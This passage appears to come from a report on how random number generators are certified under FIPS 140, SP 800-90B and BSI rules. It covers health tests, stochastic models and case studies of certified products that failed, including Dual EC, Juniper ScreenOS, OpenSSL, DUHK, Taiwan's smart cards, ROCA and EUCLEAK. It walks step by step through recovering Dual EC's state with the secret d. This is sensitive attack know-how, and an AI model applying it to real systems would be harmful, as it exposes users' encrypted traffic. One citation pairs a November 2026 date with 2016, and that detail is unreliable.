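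The restart tests also include a flawed preliminary check. The laboratory finds the value that occurs most often in any row or column and checks whether its count is too high to be chance. NIST set the threshold so that a sound source would fail 1 per cent of the time, allowing for 2,000 rows and columns. But the threshold does not allow for the laboratory picking the most frequent value separately in each one. Eight-bit samples have 256 possible values, so across all the rows and columns there are about half a million chances for a fluke. *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments* puts the theoretical failure rate at nearly 100 per cent for samples with many possible values. A source that fails gets no entropy rating, so the check as written could disqualify good hardware.

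NIST has also published errors in its worked example of the most-common-value estimate. The example has 20 samples and a p̂ of 0.4, for which the formula gives a p_u of 0.6895 and an estimate of 0.5363. The 2018 text includes those figures, along with a stray 0.6822. In a list of proposed corrections, NIST (2025) kept the 0.6822 and changed the estimate to 0.5518, which results from dividing by 20 instead of L − 1, or 19, as the formula requires. The difference is negligible with a million samples, but a laboratory that checked its software against the proposed correction would conclude that a correct program was wrong.

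### Health tests

Validation happens once, but a source can fail later because of heat, ageing or a manufacturing defect. NIST therefore requires every entropy source to test itself while it runs, and offers two approved tests. The repetition count test looks for a source stuck on one value. If the min-entropy is H, the chance that a sample is followed by C − 1 copies of itself is at most 2^(−H(C−1)). The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm probability α, and the cutoff follows:

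C = 1 + ⌈−log2(α)/H⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 2^−20, about one in a million, and H = 1, the cutoff is 21, so the source raises an alarm when it produces the same bit 21 times in a row. With the estimate of 0.993 from the earlier example, the cutoff rises to 22.

The choice of α is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting faults. At a cutoff of 21, a healthy source that produces a million bits a second would raise a false alarm every second or two. Setting α to 2^−40 raises the cutoff to 41 and makes false alarms rarer than one a week, but a fault must then be more severe or last longer for the test to detect it. Sönmez Turan and colleagues concede that the test detects only catastrophic failures. In their example, a source rated at eight bits per sample has a cutoff of six. If a fault cuts its entropy to four bits per sample, the test needs about a million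 samples to detect the fault.

The other approved test, the adaptive proportion test, is meant for less drastic failures. It takes one sample and counts how often the same value appears in a window of 1,024 bits, or 512 samples if the source has more than two possible values. For a binary source with H = 1, the alarm goes off when the count reaches 589. Hill notes in *The SP800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* that this test is unlikely to detect a failure unless one value becomes dramatically more common.

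A source that gets stuck repeating 010101 would pass both tests forever, because it never produces the same bit twice in a row and each window contains 512 zeros and 512 ones. NIST requires the vendor to document the failures it knows of or suspects, such as periodic output like this, and to add tests that detect them. The protection then depends on how well the vendor has foreseen what can go wrong. Even if a test detects the failure, some of the bad bits may already be in use, because the source does not have to hold back its output while the tests run.

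### Stochastic models

Herrero-Collantes and Garcia-Escartin (2016), in *Quantum Random Number Generators*, distinguish the randomness of a product, the string of bits, from the randomness of the process that generates it. The German rules for physical generators prioritize the process and require the developer to supply a stochastic model, a mathematical description of how the physical process produces samples. Ideally, the model is a family of probability distributions that includes the true one.

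Suppose a chip produces bits by sampling a fast oscillator at regular intervals, and thermal noise makes the oscillator's timing wander. If the wander between samples is large compared with one cycle, the oscillator could be anywhere in its cycle, and the bit is close to a fair coin toss. If the wander is tiny, the next bit depends almost entirely on the frequencies of the oscillator and the sampling clock. Those frequencies alone can still produce a long, complicated pattern with equal numbers of ones and zeros, and a black-box estimator may give it a high entropy rating. A developer with a stochastic model would calculate how much entropy a given amount of wander supports, measure the wander on the real chip, and use the result to derive a lower bound on the chip's entropy. The evaluator can question each step, including whether the noise really is thermal.

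Barker and colleagues report that for PTG.2, one class of physical generator, the developer can claim at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy per output bit, at least 0.9998 bits of Shannon entropy, or both. Shannon entropy measures average rather than worst-case unpredictability. If the bits are independent, the two thresholds are almost equally strict, since the more common bit can make up about 50.7 per cent of the output under the first and 50.8 per cent under the second. Schindler's *New AIS 20/31 with a focus on cryptographic postprocessing* lists the option of a min-entropy claim among what is new in version 3.0.

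The model also determines how the generator tests itself. BSI has no approved list of health tests, so the developer chooses them and must show that they work. For a physical source, one test has to detect total failure, and another, which the developer must fit to the model, has to catch smaller losses of entropy. In the oscillator example, the second test could check that the wander stays above the level the entropy claim depends on. A count of repeated bits would reveal a drop below that level only indirectly.

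A stochastic model is optional under SP 800-90B, but NIST and BSI are closer in principle than this difference suggests. Barker and colleagues, who work at the two agencies, agree that a trustworthy estimate requires knowledge of the underlying process, and that black-box statistics can only serve as a sanity check on that estimate. NIST announced in 2022 that it plans to emphasise stochastic models in later revisions of the SP 800-90 series.

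BSI does not require a stochastic model for non-physical sources, whose unpredictability is hard to measure. Even for physical sources, the model can be wrong. Herrero-Collantes and Garcia-Escartin point out that many physical generators rely on processes that are poorly understood and may not be fundamentally random, so a better model could make them stop looking random. They consider quantum sources better because quantum theory treats the outcomes as random, though a developer still has to show that the device measures the quantum effect and not some other noise.

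### Proof as an alternative to testing a DRBG

For DRBGs, BSI lists security requirements but no approved designs, so the developer has to supply a security proof. Proving that a design is secure does not show that the code follows the design. Ye and colleagues proved that the code in version 2.1.1 of the mbedTLS software library follows the design of HMAC-DRBG, one of NIST's approved algorithms.

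They proved that the library's C code computes the specified function for every input that meets the stated conditions, not just for tested inputs. They then proved that the function's output is indistinguishable from random to any attacker with realistic computing power. A program called a proof assistant checked every step. Attempting such a proof can also expose a bad design, as when an earlier researcher tried it on Dual EC and reached a theorem that could not be proved.

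Ye and colleagues' proof relies on standard but unproved assumptions about the hash function SHA-2. It does not cover side channels, such as timing differences that leak secrets, or the security of the steps that seed and reseed the DRBG. Most importantly, they assume that the DRBG starts from an ideally random state.

The proof was possible because NIST had specified an exact function and the code was a fixed version that anyone can compare with the function line by line. A changed version would need a new proof, just as a changed module needs a new validation. No analysis of the code can show that an attacker does not know the seed. To show that, the evaluator needs a stated model of the entropy source and measurements that could have contradicted the model but did not.

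## Certified random number generators that failed

When a certified generator is found to be predictable, the fault may lie in the specification, in the product's implementation of it, or outside the boundary that the laboratory examined. A non-endorsement clause is a fair defense if the specification was bad, because the certifier claimed only that the product followed it. The defense is much weaker if the implementation was bad, because vendors pay laboratories to find such faults. Certified products have had both specification and implementation faults, sometimes in the same product.

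### How Dual EC works

Dual EC DRBG was one of four generators in SP 800-90, which NIST published in June 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding r copies of a point P gives rP. A computer can find rP quickly even if r is hundreds of bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to recover r from P and rP.

The standard supplies two fixed points, P and Q. The generator's state is a secret number r. Writing x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A, the generator does two things at each step:

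- It outputs x(rQ) without the first 16 bits.
- It replaces r with x(rP).

On P-256, the smallest of the three curves in the standard, an x-coordinate has 256 bits, so each step outputs 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

For any such P and Q there is a number d with P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d can work out the generator's state from a short stretch of output:

1. The eavesdropper takes one 30-byte block and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them match no point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,768 candidates for rQ.
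2. The eavesdropper multiplies each candidate by d. For the right candidate, d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP.
3. The x-coordinate of rP is the generator's next state. The eavesdropper computes the next output from each candidate state and keeps the state that matches the bytes that actually came next.

From then on the eavesdropper can run the same public algorithm as the victim and get the same output.

The trick also works with ordinary numbers if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. If Q = 7 and d = 5, then P = 5 × 7 = 35. If the secret r is 12, then rQ = 84 and rP = 420, which leaves a remainder of 16. Someone who sees 84 and knows d can calculate 5 × 84 = 420 and get the same remainder without learning r. Here anyone can find d by dividing 35 by 7, but nobody can do the equivalent division on an elliptic curve in practice, so only the person who chose the points is likely to know d.

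To build in the back door, a designer picks a secret number e, publishes Q = eP and calculates d from e. The designer can instead derive Q from a published seed with a hash function, so that nobody learns d. If there is no published seed, an outsider cannot tell which method the designer used, even by examining the generator's output.

Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson tried the attack with a Q for which they knew the secret, and described the results in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, the slides for a talk in August 2007. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output identified the state uniquely, though they may have been slightly lucky. Only two of those bytes are left to check the 32,768 candidates, and each wrong candidate has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching them, so at least one wrong candidate should survive about four times in ten. A few more bytes of output would settle which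 candidate is right.

### The warnings about Dual EC

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the algorithm to the US National Security Agency (NSA), although SP 800-90 lists two NIST employees as its authors. In October 2004 one of them, John Kelsey, asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is what an attacker needs. Johnson added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not grasped the significance of this reply at the time.

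Two cryptographers at Certicom had found the attack by January 2005. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported it that year to the American standards committee working on the same text. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to be able to get FIPS validation. NIST kept the NSA's points and added an appendix on how to generate others.

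Cryptographers also found a more ordinary defect, a bias in the output bits. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the bias was larger than the designers had acknowledged, and in May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his attack. NIST published the standard in June without correcting the bias. The obvious repair was to discard many more bits at each step, which would also have closed the back door by leaving an eavesdropper too many candidates to try. Shumow and Ferguson later suggested dropping about half of each x-coordinate.

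A revision in March 2007 made the back door more reliable. Under the 2006 text, an application could mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request, and this often broke the link between a short output and the next state. The revision added one more state update at the end of each request, which restored the link. The official purpose was to protect earlier output if someone stole the current state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have provided the same protection without helping an attacker.

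When Shumow and Ferguson made the attack public, they said that the generator's security depended on nobody knowing one number, d, and that they could not tell whether the designer knew it. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. The security writer Bruce Schneier was blunter in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (November 2007), which called the weakness one "that can only be described as a backdoor". NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and that it would therefore not withdraw the algorithm. The lack of evidence meant little, because someone who held d could use it just by listening and would have every reason to keep quiet.

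NIST began testing implementations of the SP 800-90 generators in the same month. Its algorithm programme released the first version of its test tool to cover them on 14 November 2007, three months after the talk, according to NIST's *Announcements Archive*. Before that, vendors could simply affirm that their generators complied.

### The rule about default points

A vendor who distrusted Q could in principle have replaced it, but people disagree about whether a validated product could use a different Q. NIST's *SP 800-90A, Rev 1* (January 2012) supports both readings. Appendix A.1 requires "one of the following NIST approved curves with associated points" "in applications requiring certification" under FIPS 140, but it also directs anyone who wants alternative points to generate them as Appendix A.2 specifies. Appendix A.2 recommends the default points "to avoid using potentially weak points",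 but permits others if they are verifiably random.

In a September 2013 bulletin, NIST (2013) presented the alternative points as its original answer to the concern about Q and did not mention the certification rule. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a similar account in 2014. He said the NSA had wanted its points in the standard for its own use and had told NIST that everyone else could use whatever they liked.

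The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source cryptographic library, however, found the written standard unclear and asked their accredited laboratory whether they could choose the points. The laboratory told them to use the defaults. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* also reads Appendix A.1 as a ban on validating other points, and Bernstein and colleagues add that NIST's testing instructions covered only the default points.

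The evidence favours the strict reading, because the laboratories had the answers needed for known-answer tests only for the default points. The contradiction may have been an oversight. The certification rule was already in a June 2004 draft, and nobody changed it when the section on alternative points was added. Whatever the reason, a vendor who heeded the warning and generated new points would have had a safer generator but could not have had it validated.

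FIPS 140-2 did not force vendors to include Dual EC, although some critics said it did. When Edge (2014) made this claim in *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw*, a reader posting as DavidJohnston (2014) replied that any one of the four generators would do. The validation list supports this reply. In September 2013, Thales' *Of Cryptography And Conspiracy Theories* (2013) counted 66 mentions of Dual EC among 403 validated products, so most vendors had left it out.

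### Disclosure and withdrawal

On 5 September 2013, The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. Without naming Dual EC, The New York Times described a standard that NIST had adopted in 2006 and in which two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered a fatal weakness in 2007. It said that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE library.

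Whether a product enabled Dual EC by default mattered a great deal. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, listed ten vendors whose products included Dual EC, and only RSA enabled it by default. CERT/CC knew of no demonstrated or reported attacks.

In their 2014 study, *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven colleagues tested whether the back door worked in practice by attacking TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Nobody outside the NSA is known to have d, so they substituted their own points in two versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel and OpenSSL. The attack time depended mainly on how much raw output a server sent unencrypted. One version of BSAFE revealed a complete 30-byte block, and a cluster of 16 processors recovered the generator's state in about two and a half seconds.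 The other revealed only 28 bytes, which raised the maximum number of possibilities to try from 2^16 to 2^32 and the attack time to as much as 64 minutes. SChannel took between one and three hours. A thousand processors would have cut most of these times to under a minute.

In September 2013, a NIST bulletin "strongly" recommended that people stop using Dual EC, and NIST reopened the standard for comment. The following spring, NIST removed the algorithm from a new draft. Dark Reading reported that NIST based the decision on its own evaluation and on the lack of public confidence, told vendors not to wait for the final text, and advised federal agencies to question their suppliers. The final version, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015), came out in June 2015, almost eight years after the public warning.

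If a laboratory reported that a product implemented Dual EC correctly, the report was accurate, and so was the resulting certificate. The general warning about security applied to Dual EC, but it gave buyers no reason to suspect this generator more than the other three. Because NIST chooses the approved algorithms, a buyer could reasonably assume that someone there had judged Dual EC to be sound. Kelsey's notes on an early draft show that he asked colleagues at the NSA and elsewhere to check the mathematics because he had reached "the limit of my competence".

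### Juniper's ScreenOS

In October 2008 the network equipment company Juniper released version 6.2 of ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that organisations use to connect offices and remote staff. ScreenOS had a FIPS certificate that named the older ANSI X9.31 generator, rather than Dual EC, as its source of random numbers. Dual EC was only supposed to supply seeds and keys for X9.31.

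That should have been safe. The attack needs raw Dual EC output, and X9.31 would have scrambled it. But Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a revised version of a paper from 2016, took the firmware apart and found that X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. The code worked like this:

1. A routine set a counter to 0. It was then meant to fill a 32-byte buffer with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, until the counter passed 31.
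2. Before it started, it called a second routine to reseed X9.31.
3. The second routine put 32 bytes of Dual EC output into the same buffer, copied the new seed and key from there, and left the same counter at 32.
4. Back in the first routine, the counter had already passed 31, so the loop ended before it began. The buffer still held raw Dual EC output, and ScreenOS used that as its random numbers.

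In version 6.1, the counter was local to the first routine, so no other routine could change it, and the generator reseeded only once every 10,000 calls.

Version 6.2 included other changes that helped an attacker. When two devices set up a VPN connection, each sends the other a nonce, a random number that anyone on the network can read. Juniper lengthened its nonces from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes of one block of the generator's output to recover its state, so the old nonces would have been too short. Juniper also began generating nonces in advance, usually before the secret values for the same connection, which let an eavesdropper work forward from a connection's nonce to its keys.

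Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's. Kelsey, who helped write the standard, said in late 2013 that as far as he knew nobody had used alternative points, so he had apparently not heard of Juniper's. Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q, and nobody outside the company can say whether someone knew the matching d.

In 2012 an intruder broke into Juniper's source code and changed Q again. The intruder altered little besides the point's x-coordinate and the expected answer in the software's known-answer test of Dual EC. Because the new answer matched the new Q, the self-test still passed. Anyone who can edit the code can usually edit the stored answers too, so this kind of self-test protects against accidents but not intruders.

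The altered software shipped from August or September 2012 until December 2015. In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS was not vulnerable because it used its own points and passed the output through X9.31. Both reasons were wrong by then. CERT/CC, which relied on vendors' responses and public information, listed Juniper among the companies that did not enable Dual EC by default.

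Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic. Outside researchers identified the changed constant, Dual EC's Q, within days. Several suspected a second bug in the generator but read the code without seeing it, until Willem Pinckaers noticed the shared counter. Checkoway and colleagues then bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted test connections, using only the recorded traffic from each one. Juniper first restored its old Q, and promised to remove Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' results.

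Nobody could distinguish output generated with the intruder's point from that of earlier versions without knowing d, so no test of the output could have exposed the change. In the case of the 2008 bug, however, the certificate listed X9.31 but the software never ran it. A known-answer test of the X9.31 routine would have passed, because the routine itself worked. A tool that records which lines of a program execute would probably have revealed the problem in one run. The laboratory missed a failure to conform, which a disclaimer about the limits of conformance does not excuse. Checkoway and colleagues asked NIST to revisit its accreditation of laboratories and to require more thorough audits of code that handles random numbers.

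### Two flaws in OpenSSL's validated modules

OpenSSL's developers maintain a separate module for customers who need FIPS validation. In 2007 OpenSSL announced a flaw in version 1.1.1 of the module, which held certificate number 733. When the module tested itself, it loaded a fixed key and seed into the random number generator. It should then have replaced them with unpredictable values, but a coding error in the self-test prevented this. The generator kept using the test values, and its only other input was the date and time.

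If the clock counts microseconds and an attacker knows to within a second when a program made its first key, the attacker has a million possibilities to try, or about 20 bits. The output would still pass a statistical test, as a good cipher's output does.

The flaw did not affect ordinary OpenSSL or programs that contained the validated module but never switched on its FIPS mode. Customers got the weak generator only if they used the module as the certificate required. Geoff Lowe of Secure Computing Corporation found the problem, and the OpenSSL project soon had two patches. The project could not put either into the validated module without approval from the CMVP, so it sent its laboratory a change request and warned the public while it waited, not knowing how long approval would take.

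The self-test existed because, from June 2004, NIST required known-answer tests for random number generators in newly submitted modules. It no longer required the statistical tests that modules used to run at start-up. Simon, who had been through a validation around that time, pointed out in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* (2007) that a known-answer test needs a predictable generator, while customers need an unpredictable one. A testable generator therefore almost has to have two modes, and bugs can go unnoticed in the switch between them. In his own product, the test would have ruled out using a real clock as the generator's counter, because the expected answers depended on the counter going up by one each time. He would rather have shipped the less secure version that the laboratory had tested than test one mode and run another.

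The second flaw also involved modes. OpenSSL's later module, version 2.0, included Dual EC because a sponsor had paid for an implementation of everything in SP 800-90A. In December 2013 OpenSSL announced that this code had never worked because of a bug found by Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University.

FIPS 140-2 required a generator to compare each block of output with the previous one and stop if they matched. On its first call, a generator has no previous block, so it makes one, stores it for comparison and generates the next one. OpenSSL's code stored the first block but did not update the state, because the line "t = s;" was missing. When the application supplied extra input, as ordinary OpenSSL always did, the generator produced the same block again and shut itself down.

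The laboratory's known-answer tests ran in a special test mode that skipped this step, because discarding the first block would have made the answers wrong. The code passed its original validation, number 1747, and several hundred more as other companies validated their own versions and platforms. Steve Marquess, who managed the project, concluded that FIPS testing "isn't very useful for catching 'real world' problems".

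This bug happened to protect users, because a generator that cannot start cannot leak keys through a back door. The failure also showed that nobody had been using Dual EC in OpenSSL, unless they had fixed the bug without reporting it. OpenSSL decided to remove the algorithm rather than fix the bug. Edge wondered whether a developer had sabotaged the code on purpose, but considered the idea far-fetched. The case still reflects worse on testing than the 2007 flaw does, because a weak seed is hard to detect from outside, while anyone who tried to use the generator the way a customer does would have found this bug on the first call.

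### Keys that vendors built into their products

The X9.31 generator in ScreenOS was also weak, because an attacker who knew its secret key K and could guess its timestamp T needed only one output to calculate everything that followed. The generator encrypts T under K to get a value I. It then outputs R, the encryption of I ⊕ V, where V is a changing secret value and ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit (XOR). The next V is the encryption of R ⊕ I, so the attacker can calculate it from R, K and T.

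Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical State Recovery Attacks against Legacy RNG Implementations*, looked for products in which K was not secret. They reviewed the public FIPS documents for hundreds of products with this generator and found twelve that were described as having a fixed key in the code. Every copy of such a product has the same K, so anyone who takes apart one copy can learn the K used in all of them. They called the attack DUHK, for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys". Against Fortinet's FortiGate VPN devices running version 4 of its software, they recovered a private key in seconds just by observing traffic.

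The fault lay partly with the specification, which did not require vendors to generate a fresh key for each device, and partly with the vendors who used fixed keys. The vendors disclosed the fixed keys in documents that the laboratories and the CMVP accepted and that any buyer could read on a government website. Cryptographers had known since the 1990s that the X9.31 generator fails if its key leaks. NIST retired X9.31 in January 2016, before the researchers published the attack.

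### Taiwan's citizen cards

Taiwan issues its citizens smart cards for dealing with the government online. Each card generates an RSA key from two large secret primes, whose product is public. Normally, nobody can recover the primes from the product. But if two cards share a prime, anyone can find it by calculating the greatest common divisor of their products. For 77 and 91, the greatest common divisor is 7, and dividing each number by 7 gives the other primes, 11 and 13.

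Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, checked more than two million 1,024-bit keys from the public database for shared primes. They found 103 keys that shared primes. One prime, which was almost entirely zeros in binary, appeared 46 times. The card's random number generator had apparently produced only zeros, and the software had then set the top two bits and moved up to the next prime. Other shared primes had short repeating patterns. The researchers used these patterns to guess most of the digits of primes that only one card had used, and broke another 81 keys, for a total of 184.

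The manufacturer advertised the cards as having passed FIPS 140-2 at Level 2. The fault was either in the hardware that supplied the randomness or in the software that should have rejected its output. A repetition count test of the kind NIST now requires for entropy sources would have raised an alarm long before the five-hundredth zero in a row. FIPS 140 required much less at the time. NIST first listed its "Entropy Assessment" guidance, along with its guidance on entropy caveats, in August 2015.

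A laboratory would probably have missed the bad cards, because fewer than one key in 10,000 was broken. A tester who checked the keys from 100 cards would have had less than a one per cent chance of seeing a broken key. The government that held the database could have found the shared primes with a single calculation, but that calculation checks the whole population of cards, not a sample module.

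### Two failures in Common Criteria certified chips

ROCA and EUCLEAK both affected chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. ROCA arose from how the chips turned random numbers into keys, and EUCLEAK from signals that leaked while the chips used those numbers. Random number generation itself did not fail in either case.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that Infineon's library made RSA primes by a shortcut. Every prime had the form

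p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes and only k and a were random. For a 512-bit RSA key, each prime has 256 bits but only about 99 bits of it were unpredictable. The public key is the product of two such primes, so it too leaves a power of 65537 when divided by M, and anyone can recognise an affected key in moments. Breaking a 1,024-bit key took less than three months of work for one processor core in the worst case, and a 2,048-bit key less than 100 years, which an attacker can divide among thousands of cores. The chips held certificates under both Common Criteria, at EAL5 with additions, and FIPS 140-2.

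A perfect entropy source would not have helped, because the method for choosing primes discarded most of the randomness it received. BSI's recent reports exclude the strength of cryptographic algorithms, and a method for choosing primes is arguably an algorithm, so the certificates may not have covered this flaw. But evaluators who read the library's source code could have seen the shortcut.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a less disputable failure. Roche measured the electromagnetic signals from Infineon chips as they calculated digital signatures. The duration of one step, a modular inversion, depended on a secret random number. A few minutes of measurements were enough to recover that number and then the signing key. The affected products included YubiKey 5 security keys with older firmware, which an attacker with the device in hand and specialist equipment could clone.

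According to Roche, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Evaluators of smart-card chips treat resistance to this type of attack as one of the main things to check, and they can search much more freely than a FIPS laboratory working through a list of assertions. So vulnerability analysis can also miss a flaw, even when skilled people repeat it many times on the same family of products.

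### Where the faults lay

| Case | Certificate | Location of the fault | Did the certificate's terms exclude it? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | FIPS 140 | Specification | Only through the general warning about security | Cryptographers studied the published design |
| Juniper ScreenOS | FIPS 140 | Implementation, then an intruder's change | No, the named generator did not run | Juniper's code review, then outside analysis of the firmware |
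| OpenSSL, 2007 | FIPS 140 | Implementation, in the self-test | Only through the general warning | Another company reported it |
| OpenSSL Dual EC | FIPS 140 | Implementation, outside test mode | No, the approved function did not work | Academic researchers found it |
| DUHK | FIPS 140 | Specification and vendors' design choices | No, but public documents disclosed the fixed keys | Researchers read the documents |
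| Taiwan's cards | FIPS 140 | Entropy source or the checks on it | Only through the general warning | Researchers compared public keys |
| ROCA | Common Criteria and FIPS 140 | Method of generating keys | Arguably, if the method counts as an algorithm | Researchers analysed keys from the chips |
| EUCLEAK | Common Criteria | Implementation, through a side channel | No | A specialist measured the chip's emissions |

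These eight cases cannot give a failure rate, because they are famous for going badly wrong and are not a random sample of certified products. OpenSSL's two certificates are numbers 733 and 1747, so the FIPS list was already long when these failures were discovered, and researchers have never examined most of its modules this closely. Some of those modules may have undiscovered flaws, and a well-made back door might never be found. Faults outside the boundary are probably also underrepresented. If a customer's computer supplies a poor seed to a sound module, the weak keys look like the customer's mistake, and few people would look up the module's certificate.

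## How buyers, vendors and governments use security certificates

NIST writes in FIPS 140-3 that conformance is not enough to make a module secure, yet US federal agencies that need encryption must buy modules that conform. Weingart's *Introduction to FIPS 140-2* explains that agencies could waive the standard until the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 ended that option. The rule also covers systems that contractors run for agencies. It does not bind the states, though they often follow it.

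A February 2023 version of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes unvalidated cryptography as "providing no protection" and treats data encrypted with it as plaintext. If NIST revokes a module's validation, agencies must stop using the module.

Treating data encrypted by an uncertified module as unprotected makes sense as a purchasing rule. An agency with no evidence about a module has no good reason to rely on it, and few purchasing officers can judge cryptography for themselves. The rule isn't literally true, since a module encrypts data just as well the day before it gets a certificate as the day after. But it is consistent with the disclaimer that a certificate does not endorse a module, just as a hospital can require its surgeons to have medical degrees without believing that every graduate is a good surgeon.

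The economic case for such a minimum comes from George Akerlof's work on used cars, which *Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria) applies to security products. Suppose a town has 50 reliable cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay at most the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the price falls towards $1,000. Buyers of encryption have the same problem, since good and bad products look alike from outside. A trustworthy certificate lets the better vendors prove at least part of what they claim about their products.

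NIST goes a little further in the November 2026 version of the same page, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), where it offers agencies validation as a "security metric" for buying equipment. The phrase fits poorly with clause 13 of the standard, since an agency comparing two validated modules at the same level cannot tell from the level which is safer. NIST also does not mention caveats when it states the purchasing rule, so an agency could apparently comply by buying a module that carries the "no assurance" warning about its keys.

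Some buyers may want the certificate more than the configuration it covers. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) relays a sales engineer's claim that more than 90 per cent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled hardware from one vendor run it with FIPS mode off. This is hearsay about a single vendor, but it would be easy to check with a survey.

### Who pays for the evaluation and who relies on it

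Under the "Orange Book", the American standard that preceded Common Criteria, engineers at an NSA centre evaluated products themselves. A vendor needed a government sponsor, and the work often took two or three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. Governments turned to commercial laboratories, which vendors hire, to evaluate more products at lower cost.

Letting vendors choose the laboratory created a conflict of interest. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, argue that a vendor will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Governments try to prevent this by reviewing the laboratories' reports and threatening to revoke their licences. But neither Murdoch and colleagues nor Anderson and Fuloria knew of a laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost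 business.

A government can also find it awkward to challenge a laboratory that it has licensed. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected to French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, because they thought the designs were insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Rejecting the result would have cast doubt on Britain's own laboratories, and Britain accepted it.

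These arguments rest on particular cases, some of which the authors investigated themselves. They show how the incentives can work, but not how often laboratories are lenient with vendors. The absence of revoked licences could also mean that every laboratory did good work. Anderson and Fuloria reject that explanation because laboratories kept their licences no matter how many flaws later turned up in products they had evaluated.

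The person who relies on a certificate may be neither the vendor nor the buyer. For example, British shoppers typed their card PINs into terminals that banks had introduced. The Protection Profile for these terminals said that tampering with one should cost at least $25,000, but Murdoch and colleagues found that tampering with one model required only a small hole and a paperclip. They tried to find out which laboratory had evaluated that model but could not.

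A licensed laboratory had done the work, but no government body had reviewed it or issued a certificate. The banks' trade association called such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", and some vendors later called them "certified". GCHQ, the British agency responsible for Common Criteria, disclaimed responsibility. Banks were also citing certification as evidence against customers who disputed payments, often without disclosing the reports. A disclaimer addressed to the buyer does little to help these customers, who did not choose the terminal and cannot find out what the evaluators left out.

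Buyers can miss the limits of a certificate. The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect keys, was the first product to reach Level 4 under FIPS 140. The certificate covered the hardware and core software, but not the banking software that controlled how staff could use the keys. Researchers extracted keys through a flaw in that banking software. Anderson and Fuloria say, without citing a survey, that most of IBM's customers had not known about the certificate's limit.

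Willis Ware, who led a US defence task force on computer security, proposed a remedy in 1970 that combined "design certification" of a product with a separate "installation certification" of the equipment in place, including the procedures of the organisation running it. FIPS 140 and Common Criteria provide only design certification. In the earlier example of the bank and the hospital with the same validated library, an installation certifier could have checked where the hospital's server got its seed.

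### How many certified products have known flaws

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) tried to count the flaws in all Common Criteria products. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software that used vendor, product name and version number to match each product with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of security flaws. When two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89 per cent were correct.

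They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7 per cent of the total. The true figure is probably much higher, because the software found a matching product entry for only 684 certificates, and the smart-card industry, which holds about a third of all certificates, seldom reports flaws to the database. Excluding smart cards, the share is closer to 10 per cent.

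About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so the evaluators could not have looked them up. The other 41 per cent were already public, but some may have been patched before certification. A vendor can patch a flaw without changing the version number that the software matched, and certification documents often don't list the patches a product includes.

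The researchers also tested whether products that underwent more demanding evaluations had fewer or milder flaws. They excluded smart cards and counted only flaws disclosed while the certificate was valid. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that products with stricter requirements tended to have fewer or less severe flaws.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
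|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
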